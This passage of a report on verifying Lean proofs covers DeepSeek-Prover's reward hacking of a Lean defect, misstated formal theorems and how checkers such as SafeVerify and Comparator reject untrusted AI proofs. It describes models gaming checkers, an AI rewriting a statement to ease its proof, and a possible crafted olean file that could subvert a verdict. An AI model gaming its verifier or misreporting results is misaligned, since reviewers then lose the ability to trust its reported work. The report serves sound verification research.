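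`#print axioms` and SafeVerify found the problem because they start from the name of the required theorem. An autograder that Rob Lewis had written for marking students' Lean homework also found it. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, points out that `#print axioms` would have exposed the error in an unintended way, by failing to find the theorem rather than by listing `sorryAx`. A script that only searched the command's output for `sorryAx` could therefore have missed the error.

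`#print axioms` also had a defect at the time. While investigating, Zhu found a theorem containing a `sorry` for which a pre-release of Lean 4.19.0 reported no axioms. Lean did print an error for that theorem, so a build would have failed. Someone who ran both a build and the axiom command, and required a proper result from each, would have caught either defect.

A missing theorem is easiest to overlook when it is the main result. If Lean drops a lemma, the proofs that use it fail, but usually nothing else in the project uses the final theorem. In Rute's thread *What are all the checks in Mathlib* (2025), Yury Kudryashov acknowledged that Mathlib's maintainers would not notice that such a theorem was missing until somebody tried to use it. Kevin Buzzard replied that Mathlib would have rejected these particular proofs anyway, because its automatic tests fail if a tactic prints suggestions.

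### Did the model cheat?

Zhu first thought the search tactic and the second mistake had appeared together in the MiniF2F proof by coincidence. Within a day, he found that the unusual lemmas in one of the Putnam proofs contributed to the same failure, and concluded that the small model had discovered and exploited the defect.

DeepSeek's published results support him. When it wrote proofs without reasoning first, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while the large model solved 16. The large model did better this way on the paper's other benchmarks. Reasoning first improved the small model's scores on those benchmarks but cut its PutnamBench score from 23 to 11. Both results would make sense if the small model had learned to trigger a defect on PutnamBench, mainly when it skipped the reasoning.

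The training method is enough to explain the behaviour, and none of this shows that the model meant to deceive anyone. When it writes a proof without reasoning first, it leaves no record of a plan. According to Ren and colleagues, a proof earned a reward of 1 during reinforcement learning if the checking program accepted it and 0 otherwise, and another stage of training added accepted proofs to the examples that the model learned to imitate. Each round of reinforcement learning produced 8,192 proofs, so the model had many chances to trigger the defect by accident. Once it had, training would have made similar proofs more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, stresses that the term does not imply a conscious plan.

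One objection is that a trick that can "prove" anything should have appeared in many more solutions. Only one of the 439 published MiniF2F solutions used it, which surprised Rute. Another user, Leni Aniva, guessed that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough. Outsiders cannot settle this without DeepSeek's training records, but the reward explanation requires fewer assumptions than an intention to cheat.

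One remedy is to use a stricter checker during training. GasStationManager recommended that AI companies do this even if it slows training. Chris Bailey replied that re-checking a whole project with the kernel would take too long in a training loop. That is a good reason not to run every check on every attempt, but looking up whether the required theorem exists takes very little time.

### An audit of three provers

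The small model was still producing such proofs when other researchers used it in 2026. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested a proof search method that builds a tree of possible plans and spends more attempts on the branches that look promising. They compared it with asking a model for many complete proofs. They used three provers (DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B) on MiniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics benchmarks.

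They then added `#print axioms` to every proof that had compiled, ran Lean again and rejected any proof that depended on `sorryAx`. They found no such proof from the Goedel or Kimina prover on any benchmark. The DeepSeek prover had produced some, but only on PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
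| Complete proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With 128 attempts, more than 40% of the DeepSeek prover's apparent solutions were false, whether it used tree search or generated complete proofs. The audit also changed the ranking of the provers. With tree search and 128 attempts, the DeepSeek prover appeared to solve 44 problems to the Goedel prover's 36, but the audit reduced its count to 25 and left the Goedel prover's unchanged. With the DeepSeek prover, tree search still solved about two and a half times as many problems as generating complete proofs, so the audit changed the comparison between the two methods less than it changed the scores.

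Tree search also produced more false proofs. Vamshi and Yang suggest that it may bring out a tendency the model already has, rather than cause the problem itself. The PutnamBench figures come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

These false proofs got through differently from those of 2025. Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, which does add the theorem to the environment and record that it depends on `sorryAx`. When Morrison ran a small example on that version, Lean printed the usual warning. The Kimina Lean Server, which ran Lean for Vamshi and Yang, had also correctly labelled one of DeepSeek's false proofs as incomplete in May 2025. The 2026 evaluation therefore probably had this information and failed to use it. Upgrading Lean fixes the missing warning, but that doesn't help if the evaluation script doesn't check for it.

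### What a search of the text misses

Before the audit, the false proofs had passed a standard check that searches the source text for the word `sorry`. This search is fast and catches obvious gaps, but it misses a placeholder that `apply?` inserts while Lean is running, because the word never appears in the source. It can also reject a good proof if a comment contains the word.

Adding `apply?` to the list of forbidden words helps with this problem. In 2025 the user Deming Xu searched DeepSeek's MiniF2F solutions for `apply?` and found it in only one file, the same one that failed the axiom check. But `apply?` sometimes finds a complete proof, so a ban would also reject some valid proofs, and it would not catch a different tactic with a similar defect. Vamshi and Yang therefore used known text patterns only to pick out suspicious proofs, and based every rejection on the axiom list.

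Wang noticed the DeepSeek proofs because they looked odd to an experienced reader. But Rute worries that the next defect might involve one of Lean's more powerful tactics, which can legitimately finish a hard proof in a single word. A false proof would then look the same as a good one. He also shows that a file can change the meaning of a familiar symbol and still pass the build, lean4checker and `#print axioms`. The proof is then complete and uses acceptable axioms, but it proves a different theorem from the one it appears to prove.

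## Lean proofs of something other than the announced claim

A file can prove the wrong theorem without redefining any symbols. Its author, or the AI model that wrote it, may have misstated the theorem or announced more than the theorem covers. The kernel cannot detect either fault, because the announcement is not part of its input.

### A Collatz proof and two Riemann projects

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* (July 2025), Sweeney asked the Lean community about somebody's claim to have proved it in a Lean file of about 140 lines with no `sorry`.

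Six minutes later, Aaron Liu pointed out that the statement did not exclude zero. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and half of 0 is 0, so the sequence starting at 0 never reaches 1. The formal statement was false, so no correct proof of it could exist.

The file had not passed Lean either. It imported a part of Mathlib that nobody could find, and after the imports were fixed, Lean reported 32 errors. One step required Lean to verify that 2 is at most 3/2, which is false. Reviewers suspected that a language model had written the project, although its author had denied using AI.

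Ruben Van de Velde saw some progress in this, because people used to have to read an obscure PDF to find the mistake and can now point out that the code doesn't compile. Eric Wieser replied that such authors often insist that it does. They have run `lake build`, which succeeded because nobody had specified which files to build.

The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and is closely tied to the distribution of primes. It states that every zero of the function lies on one line, called the critical line, apart from a well-understood family of exceptions. In *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Logan (April 2025) offered the community a project of more than 1,000 lines to test, and said that it compiled and contained no `sorry`.

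David Loeffler replied within hours that the project proved nothing of the kind. Its final claim was a definition, and a definition only gives a statement a name. Lean accepts the following line without complaint, because it doesn't assert that the statement is true:

```
def Claim : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

The named statement was also too weak. It was only that certain numbers on the critical line are zeros, whereas the hypothesis is that there are no further zeros elsewhere. Mathematicians already knew that some zeros lie on the line. The code leading up to the claim also declared axioms for the hard steps, which a search for `sorry` doesn't find. Loeffler added that line 30 could never have compiled, because it took the derivative of a function in a way Mathlib has never allowed.

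Logan accepted the criticism, said he had rushed out a sketch and had not meant to mislead anyone, and posted a rebuilt version the same day. He announced that it had no axioms and a full proof. Joshua Grosso found this in it:

```
theorem zeta_resonator_proves_RH : True := by trivial
```

In Lean, `True` is a statement that holds automatically, and a theorem's name has no effect on its meaning. On its own, this line compiles, contains no `sorry` and needs no axioms. As with the weak statement in the first version, a reader can find this fault only by reading the theorem's statement.

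A few weeks later, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a formal proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Michael Rothgang looked at the files and found that the project's zeta function was a placeholder that returned 0 for every input, and that a second function always returned 1. González answered that the current version had replaced the placeholders, but Johan Commelin pointed him to a file in that version and remarked that it should be easy to prove the hypothesis false from the file's definitions. If zeta is 0 everywhere, then every complex number is a zero, including those off the critical line.

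### How a true theorem can mislead

Careful authors make subtler mistakes, partly because some of Lean's basic operations differ from the ones taught at school. Lean accepts all three of these theorems:

```
theorem a : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩

theorem b : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩

theorem c (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The first is that some natural number equals itself minus one. This holds because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean has to return a natural number, so it stops at zero, and 0 − 1 is 0. The second is that 1 divided by some real number is 0, which holds because Lean defines division by zero as 0.

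These conventions do no harm if the author remembers them. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) gives an example from engineering, in which someone estimates an unknown quantity θ by measuring y = φθ and dividing y by φ. If φ is 0, the estimate in Lean is 0 whatever θ is. The theorem that the estimate equals θ is false without the condition φ ≠ 0, so the author has to add that condition to prove it. The convention is more dangerous when it makes a claim easier to prove. For example, a theorem stating that there is a number of samples n for which the total error divided by n is below 1% can be proved with n = 0, because Lean evaluates the division as 0.

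Theorem c assumes that a natural number n is less than 0. No such number exists, so the assumption is contradictory and any conclusion follows from it. The theorem is true but can never be applied. Contradictions are harder to see in a long file, because they may arise only from several assumptions together, and because Lean lets authors declare assumptions on a separate line that applies to the theorems below it. The command `#check` prints a theorem's full statement, including every assumption.

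`#print axioms` does not list the assumptions in a theorem's statement, because they are not axioms. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) mentions two openly conditional Lean libraries that illustrate the difference. Axiom Math's library on gaps between primes takes the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, a known result, as a named assumption for one of its main bounds. Arend Mellendijk's project to formalize that same theorem declares two earlier results as axioms. `#print axioms` lists Mellendijk's axioms for any theorem that depends on them, but a reader has to look at the theorem's statement to find Axiom Math's assumption.

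### Erdős problems that were easier than intended

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 and put them on a website, erdosproblems.com. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems stated in Lean, including many of Erdős's. An AI system can work directly on a Lean statement without anyone going back to what Erdős wrote.

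Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told the Lean community on 30 November 2025 that Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, had solved Erdős Problem 124 by itself. Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm, "before everyone goes crazy", that the formal statement was right. He also asked whether the literature already contained a solution.

Bloom answered the same day. The proof was correct, and it settled a question Erdős had asked in two 1997 problem collections. But Erdős had first asked a harder version in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof did not appear to resolve that version. Bloom thought the easier version was about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously.

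Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes two mathematicians who seem to disagree. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, believed the Lean statement was either faithful to the conjecture on the website or stronger than it. Terence Tao said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the answer followed from a known result called Brown's criterion. This criterion is a simple test for whether every positive whole number is a sum of distinct members of a given sequence.

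Both can be right, because the Lean statement can match the website, and the website can match a text by Erdős, while that text states an easier problem than he intended. Comparing the Lean statement with the website could not have revealed such a mistake. It is uncertain whether Erdős miswrote the problem. Bloom called this idea speculation and noted that the 1996 authors may have missed the easy argument.

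Harmonic announced on its news page that Aristotle had solved several open Erdős problems. John Baez reported that for one of them, Problem 480, Aristotle had found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. He reported this while correcting an earlier post that had credited the work to the wrong company.

Readers of Problem 728 repaired a flaw in it before they accepted a solution. The problem asks how large a + b − n can be if a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, where n! stands for 1 · 2 · … · n. Without further conditions, the answer is trivial. If b = n, then a + b − n equals a, and the condition becomes that a! · n! divides n! · a!. These are the same number, so a can be arbitrarily large.

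In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a Lean proof of a better version. Sothanaphan (2026) translated the proof into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The theorem requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for a fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, which rules out b = n. Under this restriction, it states that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many choices of a, b and n satisfy the divisibility condition with a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

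This theorem is difficult only because of the size condition. Without it, taking b = n and a suitable a near log n would prove the rest in one line. The same Lean proof, with a and b both very close to n/2, could prove a statement that omitted the condition, but that statement would be worthless to a reader. In the introduction, Sothanaphan describes the theorem as giving only the size of a + b − n, although the theorem printed below includes the condition.

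Tao said the problem was solved after some feedback on an initial attempt, and "in the spirit of the problem" as the website's community had reconstructed it. He later added that the AI solution was the first to address the problem partly because the original wording was poor. By then, Tao reported, Carl Pomerance had shown that the methods in one of his own earlier papers also gave a solution.

DeepMind's attempt on the Erdős problems gives some idea of how often a correct proof fails to answer the intended question. Its graders found that 137 of 200 candidate solutions were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but DeepMind called only 13 of them, or 6.5% of the 200, "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for turning research papers into Lean, cites the 6.5% and says that a Lean proof without `sorry` closes this gap. A Lean check would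 close most of it by rejecting the flawed arguments, but a technically correct answer to a misread question can still pass the kernel.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument that it supposedly checks. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) started from a proof drafted by ChatGPT, which Aristotle then formalized. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only after the formal proof was complete. The draft needed a mapping that never sends two inputs to the same output, but the one it defined sometimes did. This confused them until they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and discovered that Aristotle had replaced the mapping with one that worked, so Lean had checked a valid proof of the theorem but not the argument in the draft.

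### When the proof covers part of the claim

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Many of them, but not all, have Lean proofs, so the collection as a whole is not formally verified. If a manuscript has a Lean file, a reader still has to check whether the file proves the main theorem, a special case or a lemma.

Mejari and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The formalized theorem is that a solution can break down in finite time in a *forced* system, where an outside force acts on the fluid. Leaving out the word "forced" would make it a different theorem. Nobody had independently reviewed the result when Mejari and colleagues wrote their paper.

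For software, a difference between the theorem proved and the claim announced can be a security problem. Kim Morrison built lean-zip, a compression library, with Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns exactly the original data.

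The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack the library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent then used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. In 105 million runs over about 19 hours, it found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two defects.

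One defect was in the part that reads ZIP archives. It reads a compressed file's size from the archive's header and requests that much memory without checking the number, so a tiny archive with an enormous size in its header can crash the program. No theorem covered this part. The other defect was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. For extremely large requests, the calculation of the required memory overflowed to a small number, so the runtime reserved too little space and then wrote past the end of it. This affected every version of Lean released before the post appeared, and a developer had already submitted a fix by then.

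Neither defect contradicts the theorem, so it is fair to object to the post's title, which suggests otherwise. The runtime defect doesn't cast doubt on the kernel's check of lean-zip either, since anyone can re-check the proof with nanoda, which doesn't use that runtime. But users of a compression tool run the whole program, including the archive reader and the runtime, so "verified end to end", the post's summary of the claim made for lean-zip, overstates the assurance they get.

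The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send a file made some other way. By itself, the theorem would even hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. lean-zip's other proofs cover more, including the compression format, but a reader has to read their statements to learn this. The post compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, which found bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation passes.

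Hickey is unusually explicit about such boundaries. Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, he directed a group of Claude agents that built a compiler, a small operating layer and a processor design, and he submitted the design for manufacture. His paper's title describes a chain "from Application to Silicon", but he explains in the text that different programs check different links.

The Lean kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files that a Lean program generates. SAT-based tools check the next two steps, from those files to the hardware description that the chip tools read, and from that description to the final network of logic gates. For each step, they search for an input on which the versions before and after it behave differently. Hickey writes that Lean could not check these two steps because no public tool translates general hardware descriptions into Lean.

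In the chip design that Hickey first submitted, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), or 31.9%, came from files that the Lean-checked program had generated. Agents wrote the hardware description for the other 614 directly. Hickey then revised the design, which now has 1,468 flip-flops, but he has not repeated the audit, so he gives no percentage for it. No chip existed when he wrote, so nobody had tested whether the manufactured circuit would behave like the design.

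All of this is Hickey's account of his own project. He also claims that errors occur "exactly" where statements and designs are made, which would be a strong reason to focus human attention there. His records support this claim only loosely. The errors caught in the mathematical part of the project are numbered up to 256, but he had classified only the first 78, and elsewhere he declines to say which kind was most common.

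### How to review a formal statement

Pollack advises reading the formal statement and every definition it depends on, which would have exposed González's stubs in minutes. A reader can usually stop at Mathlib's own definitions. Mejari and colleagues recommend writing the formal statement before the proof, with `sorry` in place of the proof, so that an author can compare it with the written theorem symbol by symbol.

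Reading works less well for long definitions, which can look right but contain a small mistake. Proving a known fact about the definition can help catch such mistakes. One such fact is that the zeta function equals π²/6 at 2, which rules out a stub that always returns 0. An even better test is to prove that the new definition agrees with Mathlib's. A project with its own zeta function could prove that it equals Mathlib's, and then use Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which many people have examined.

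Hickey uses a related method for statements that are hard to read. His agents restate each result in simpler vocabulary and prove in Lean that the original implies the restatement. A reader can therefore rely on the restatement without understanding the original, though the restatement may be weaker.

Testing small cases catches many mistakes with little effort. The first values to try are the ones that authors forget, such as 0, the empty set and equal inputs. Trying 0 exposed the mistake in the Collatz file, and trying b = n exposed the one in Problem 728. If a theorem has several assumptions, somebody should produce an example that satisfies them all, which is impossible for theorem c.

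A theorem prover can also try to refute the statement. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that when Harmonic gave its prover Aristotle several chapters of Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook, it found four exercises that were false as written and supplied counterexamples. It also found that two others included an unnecessary assumption. If a proof is surprisingly easy, such as a few lines that settle a famous open problem, the statement is the first thing to check.

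An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can make its task easier by changing the statement. For Problem 367, Alexeev therefore wrote the final statement by hand and let Aristotle complete the proof, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. *LeanMarathon* keeps its target statements in a separate file, so programs can confirm that the submitted theorem matches the target, and a person has to review only the target. The reviewer should know the subject, because the target can also be wrong, as it was in Problems 124 and 480. For its set of open Erdős problems, Epoch AI had Bloom review every statement that a machine had translated into Lean.

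If the formal and written statements differ, the written one may be wrong. Mejari and colleagues formalized a lemma from a standard textbook by Lennart Ljung, about recovering a random disturbance e from a filtered signal v. In one simple case, each value of v is the current value of e minus half the previous one. If e halves at every step, v is always 0, and the textbook's formula cannot recover e. Such a sequence has probability zero under the book's assumptions, so the lemma holds with probability one, but its wording suggests that it holds for every possible disturbance. The researchers found this counterexample by working out why one step of the textbook proof did not pass Lean's check without further justification.

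An author can save readers much of this work by explaining how the proved theorem differs from the announced claim. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, includes a disproof of one form of Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The package's description states the theorem in words, lists its axioms and says that the result is weaker than another formal version of the problem. The package proves that the number of pairs can exceed n^(1 + C/log log n) for any constant C. The other version requires a fixed extra power of n, which is a stronger result because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

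### The December 2025 debate on standards

At the end of 2025, Rute argued in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that the Lean community was not ready for the proofs it was about to receive. Amateurs had begun to use Lean to show that their work was correct, professional mathematicians who barely knew Lean were having AI translate their proofs, and AI systems were proving new theorems. But the community had no agreed standard for a Lean proof of an important or disputed result.

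Rute asked for clear guidance, thorough testing of the comparison tool comparator, and "challenge files", in which a trusted person states an open problem with `sorry` in place of the proof. He would not forbid additional axioms, since a proof may depend on an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but he thought each added axiom made a proof twice as hard to trust.

Buzzard doubted that the people who most needed guidance would read it. He thought they would believe a language model that had learned to flatter them. Patrick Stevens suggested having them paste the guidance into the model, which might then find the faults in its own work. Chris Henson agreed that no technology would solve the social problem, but still wanted a standard tool that was easy to use.

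Elliot Glazer wanted each open problem in its own file, which anyone could paste into Lean's online editor. He imagined a website where someone could submit a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and see either a congratulatory message or the first error. Rute worried that this design was too narrowly aimed at people who can't run Lean themselves, and thought a serious author should be able to supply a working project. Glazer replied that serious mathematicians were also confused about when Lean has really certified a proof.

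Participants also disagreed about the main danger. Rute's opening posts focused on authors and AI systems that exploit quirks of Lean, although he later wondered whether he was giving this too much attention. Alexeev thought wrong formal statements were the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat, and wanted the community's existing guide, "Did you prove it?", to say so. He admitted that he could have used the guide himself, because he had published proofs without realising that they relied on `native_decide`. Bhavik Mehta replied that the guide's last section already covered wrong statements, though not by name, and agreed that they deserved more emphasis.

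Challenge files need trusted definitions, and Joseph Myers pointed out that many were missing from Mathlib. Formal Conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that its contributors intended to add to Mathlib eventually. Moving it takes time because somebody has to prove enough about each definition to show that it means what it should. Yaël Dillies replied that DeepMind was more or less paying him to do this.

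Timothy Chow thought the community should concentrate on famous conjectures, where many people can examine one formal statement. An ordinary lemma in a new paper is harder to check, because a typical referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the text, even if the author is honest and helpful. Chow proposed setting that problem aside for now. Glazer, who had raised the same case earlier, thought the best advice anyone could currently give such a referee was to consult a Lean expert.

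## How two benchmarks check proofs from untrusted models

Epoch AI runs two benchmarks, similar to Rute's challenge files, in which language models try to settle open conjectures in Lean. Because the conjectures are open, there is no answer key, and a score is only as reliable as the procedure for accepting proofs.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Google DeepMind researchers had translated into Lean with an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them with a limit of $50 per conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used 68 harder conjectures that Bloom chose from his website of Erdős problems. With a limit of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two and four other models settled none. Mathematicians and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to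 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

In a separate run that cost more than the limit, Astra disproved a conjecture about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Erdős had called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Adamczewski and Bloom were confident when they reported the result that the proof was correct, because of the checking procedure, although mathematicians had not yet properly "digested" it.

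### From the statement to the verdict

In both benchmarks, the organisers supply the formal statement. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 statements came from Formal Conjectures. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain, and said it was seeking further expert review.

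The model then works in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. It can run any command and use Lean, Mathlib, Python and the computer algebra system SageMath, but it has no network connection. It could alter its copy of Mathlib or the statement, but this would achieve nothing, because only the Lean source text of its proof leaves the container.

FrontierMath Erdős sends this text to a second container with a clean Lean installation, where Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, compiles the proof and decides whether to accept it. OEIS Open divides this work between two more containers. One compiles the proof into an olean file, Lean's format for compiled files. The other compiles the organisers' own copy of the statement and runs SafeVerify on the two compiled files. Compiling a proof runs its author's code, so Adamczewski separated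 that step from the program that gives the verdict.

Both checkers apply three tests:

- **Statement.** The submission must prove the organisers' theorem. The checkers compare the core expressions that Lean produces, so similar wording is not enough. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 for integers would fail if the organisers had asked about natural numbers. Definitions used in the statement must match too. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, give the example of a file that "proves" √4 = 4 after defining its own square root function.
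- **Axioms.** The proof may depend only on `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. This excludes `sorry` and any axiom that the model has added.
- **Replay.** The kernel checks the submitted definitions and proofs again from the beginning. Lean is also a programming language, and a file can contain code that adds a theorem to the compiled result without the kernel ever seeing it. A replay exposes such a theorem.

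None of these tests can detect a Lean statement that misrepresents the original question. OEIS Open includes a question by Neil Sloane about whether one sequence matches, after a shift, another sequence printed in a paper. The Lean version defined the printed sequence in terms of the first one, so a shift of 0 proved the claim immediately. The proof cost $3, passed every test and counts as a solved conjecture. Adamczewski did not review the statements himself and thinks at least some of them are probably wrong.

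### What SafeVerify and Comparator each trust

*SafeVerify* takes two compiled files, a target containing the required statements and a submission containing the proofs. It replays both through the kernel, then checks that every declaration in the target appears in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same content, unless the target's version contains a `sorry` to be filled in.

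SafeVerify does not replay the imported libraries, so whoever runs it has to supply a clean copy of Mathlib. It also does not protect the computer while Lean compiles the submission, so OEIS Open needs a separate container for that.

The remaining weakness is the olean format. Lean loads these files directly into memory without fully checking their structure, so a sophisticated attacker might construct one that interferes with the program reading it. In OEIS Open, that program is SafeVerify, so such a file could change the verdict even though the containers protect the rest of the system. There is no sign that any model has tried this.

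Lean's *Comparator* avoids the problem by working from exports. It builds the organisers' file in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can change on the computer, and exports the result as plain data. It then does the same with the submission, so it already has the organisers' statement before the submission's code runs. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two exports, checks the axioms and replays the submission through the kernel.

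Someone who relies on Comparator still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system, the kernel and Comparator itself. The organisers' file must also be sound, along with everything it imports and the configuration that tells Lean how to build the project. The submission must not have been compiled on the same machine beforehand, because its code could have altered the organisers' file.

### A Comparator configuration

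The theorem `easy` from the beginning of this report can serve as an example. The person who wants a proof writes the challenge file, `Challenge.lean`:

```
theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := sorry
```

The person or model offering a proof supplies `Solution.lean`:

```
theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

A third file contains the settings:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
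  "theorem_names": ["easy"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The first two settings name the files. `theorem_names` lists the theorems that the solution must prove, and Comparator guarantees nothing about theorems not on this list. Because Comparator looks for each listed theorem by name, it would reject a file like DeepSeek's, from which Lean had silently dropped the theorem.

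`permitted_axioms` could contain other axioms, such as a known result that nobody has formalized yet. Anyone who reads "Comparator accepted the proof" should therefore ask to see this list. `easy` needs no axioms, so it would pass even if the list were empty.

The last setting adds a second replay with the independent checker nanoda, so a false proof that exploits a soundness bug in Lean's kernel would also have to get past nanoda. The setting is optional, and the example configuration in Comparator's documentation leaves it off.

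In some challenges, the solver must also supply a definition, such as a number with a certain property. Comparator can check that the definition has the right type but not that it is an informative answer. Suppose the solver must supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and the intended answer is `True` or `False`. The solver could supply the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. Lean therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

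Formal Conjectures includes a question of this kind, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each value. A model has to prove or disprove one of them.

### The same submissions under both checkers

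Adamczewski checked SafeVerify's results by running Comparator on all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions for the 492 conjectures. SafeVerify had accepted solutions to 147 of them. Comparator rejected the submissions for five of these, whose formal statements had what Adamczewski calls "an unusual defect". Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. The total fell to 144, and the score fell from 30% to 29%.

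These seven differences came from faulty statements and resource limits. Adamczewski does not attribute any of them to a trick by the model, so the check gives no reason to think that Opus 4.8 deceived SafeVerify. Epoch AI will still use Comparator in future versions of the benchmark, as it already does for FrontierMath Erdős.

This comparison could miss some errors. Both checkers replay proofs through Lean's own kernel, so a soundness bug in the kernel could lead both to accept a false proof. Comparator, for example, did not stop a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that relied on such a bug. Both checkers also started from the same formal statements, so their agreement does not show that those statements express the original conjectures.

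Outsiders can repeat the comparison because Adamczewski published the accepted proofs, the rejected submissions and the checker's output. DeepMind's own system, AlphaProof Nexus, had attempted the same conjectures earlier. Its paper reports 44 solutions, but the accompanying collection contains only 38 proofs, so outsiders can't re-check the other six.

### Four levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference arranges the available checks in order of strictness. Each level adds to the protection of the one before.

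| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, so bugs in tactics do no harm | The lemmas behind the theorem have no gaps, and nobody has added a false axiom |
| `#print axioms` | Reveals `sorry` in any lemma the theorem uses, and any added axiom | The authors of the file and its libraries are honest |
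| lean4checker | Finds theorems that reached the compiled file without a proper kernel check | The compiled file has a valid structure, building it did no damage, and nobody has changed how Lean reads the statement |
| Comparator | Protects against harmful code during the build and against a changed statement | The challenge file is right, and the sandbox, Comparator and the kernel work |

Most Lean users need only the first two levels. People who write their own proofs have no reason to hide an unchecked theorem in them, and the tick and the axiom list catch the mistakes they are likely to make.

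lean4checker also helps honest authors, because Lean itself can lose track of what the kernel has checked, for instance when it processes several proofs at once. The manual recommends running it automatically whenever a project changes. As with DeepSeek's files, though, it cannot tell whether the required theorem is there.

The manual reserves Comparator for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. A benchmark that runs AI agents is also high-risk, because the agents make hundreds of attempts and a single way around the checker could affect many results. After the DeepSeek episode in May 2025, Rute (2025) proposed an official tool of this kind because SafeVerify and Rob Lewis's autograder had no official support. Lean's developers later built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions.

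### Why proofs by `native_decide` fail

Neither benchmark accepts a proof that uses `native_decide`. For the calculation, the kernel receives only an axiom stating that the compiled program returned "true", rather than a proof term. Replaying the proof cannot test that axiom because the checkers do not run the compiler.

Compiled code can also differ from the definitions the kernel checks. For speed, Lean lets authors attach a replacement to a function that compiled code uses instead, and Lean does not verify that the two versions give the same results. Anyone who trusts a proof by `native_decide` therefore has to trust the compiler and every such replacement, including any that the proof's author added. This is acceptable for established tools in Lean's standard library, as the manual notes for `bv_decide`, but not for a file from an untrusted model.

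The rule costs something, since it also excludes good proofs. Szeider's theorem about 18 people, with its 1,027 additional axioms, would fail both benchmarks.

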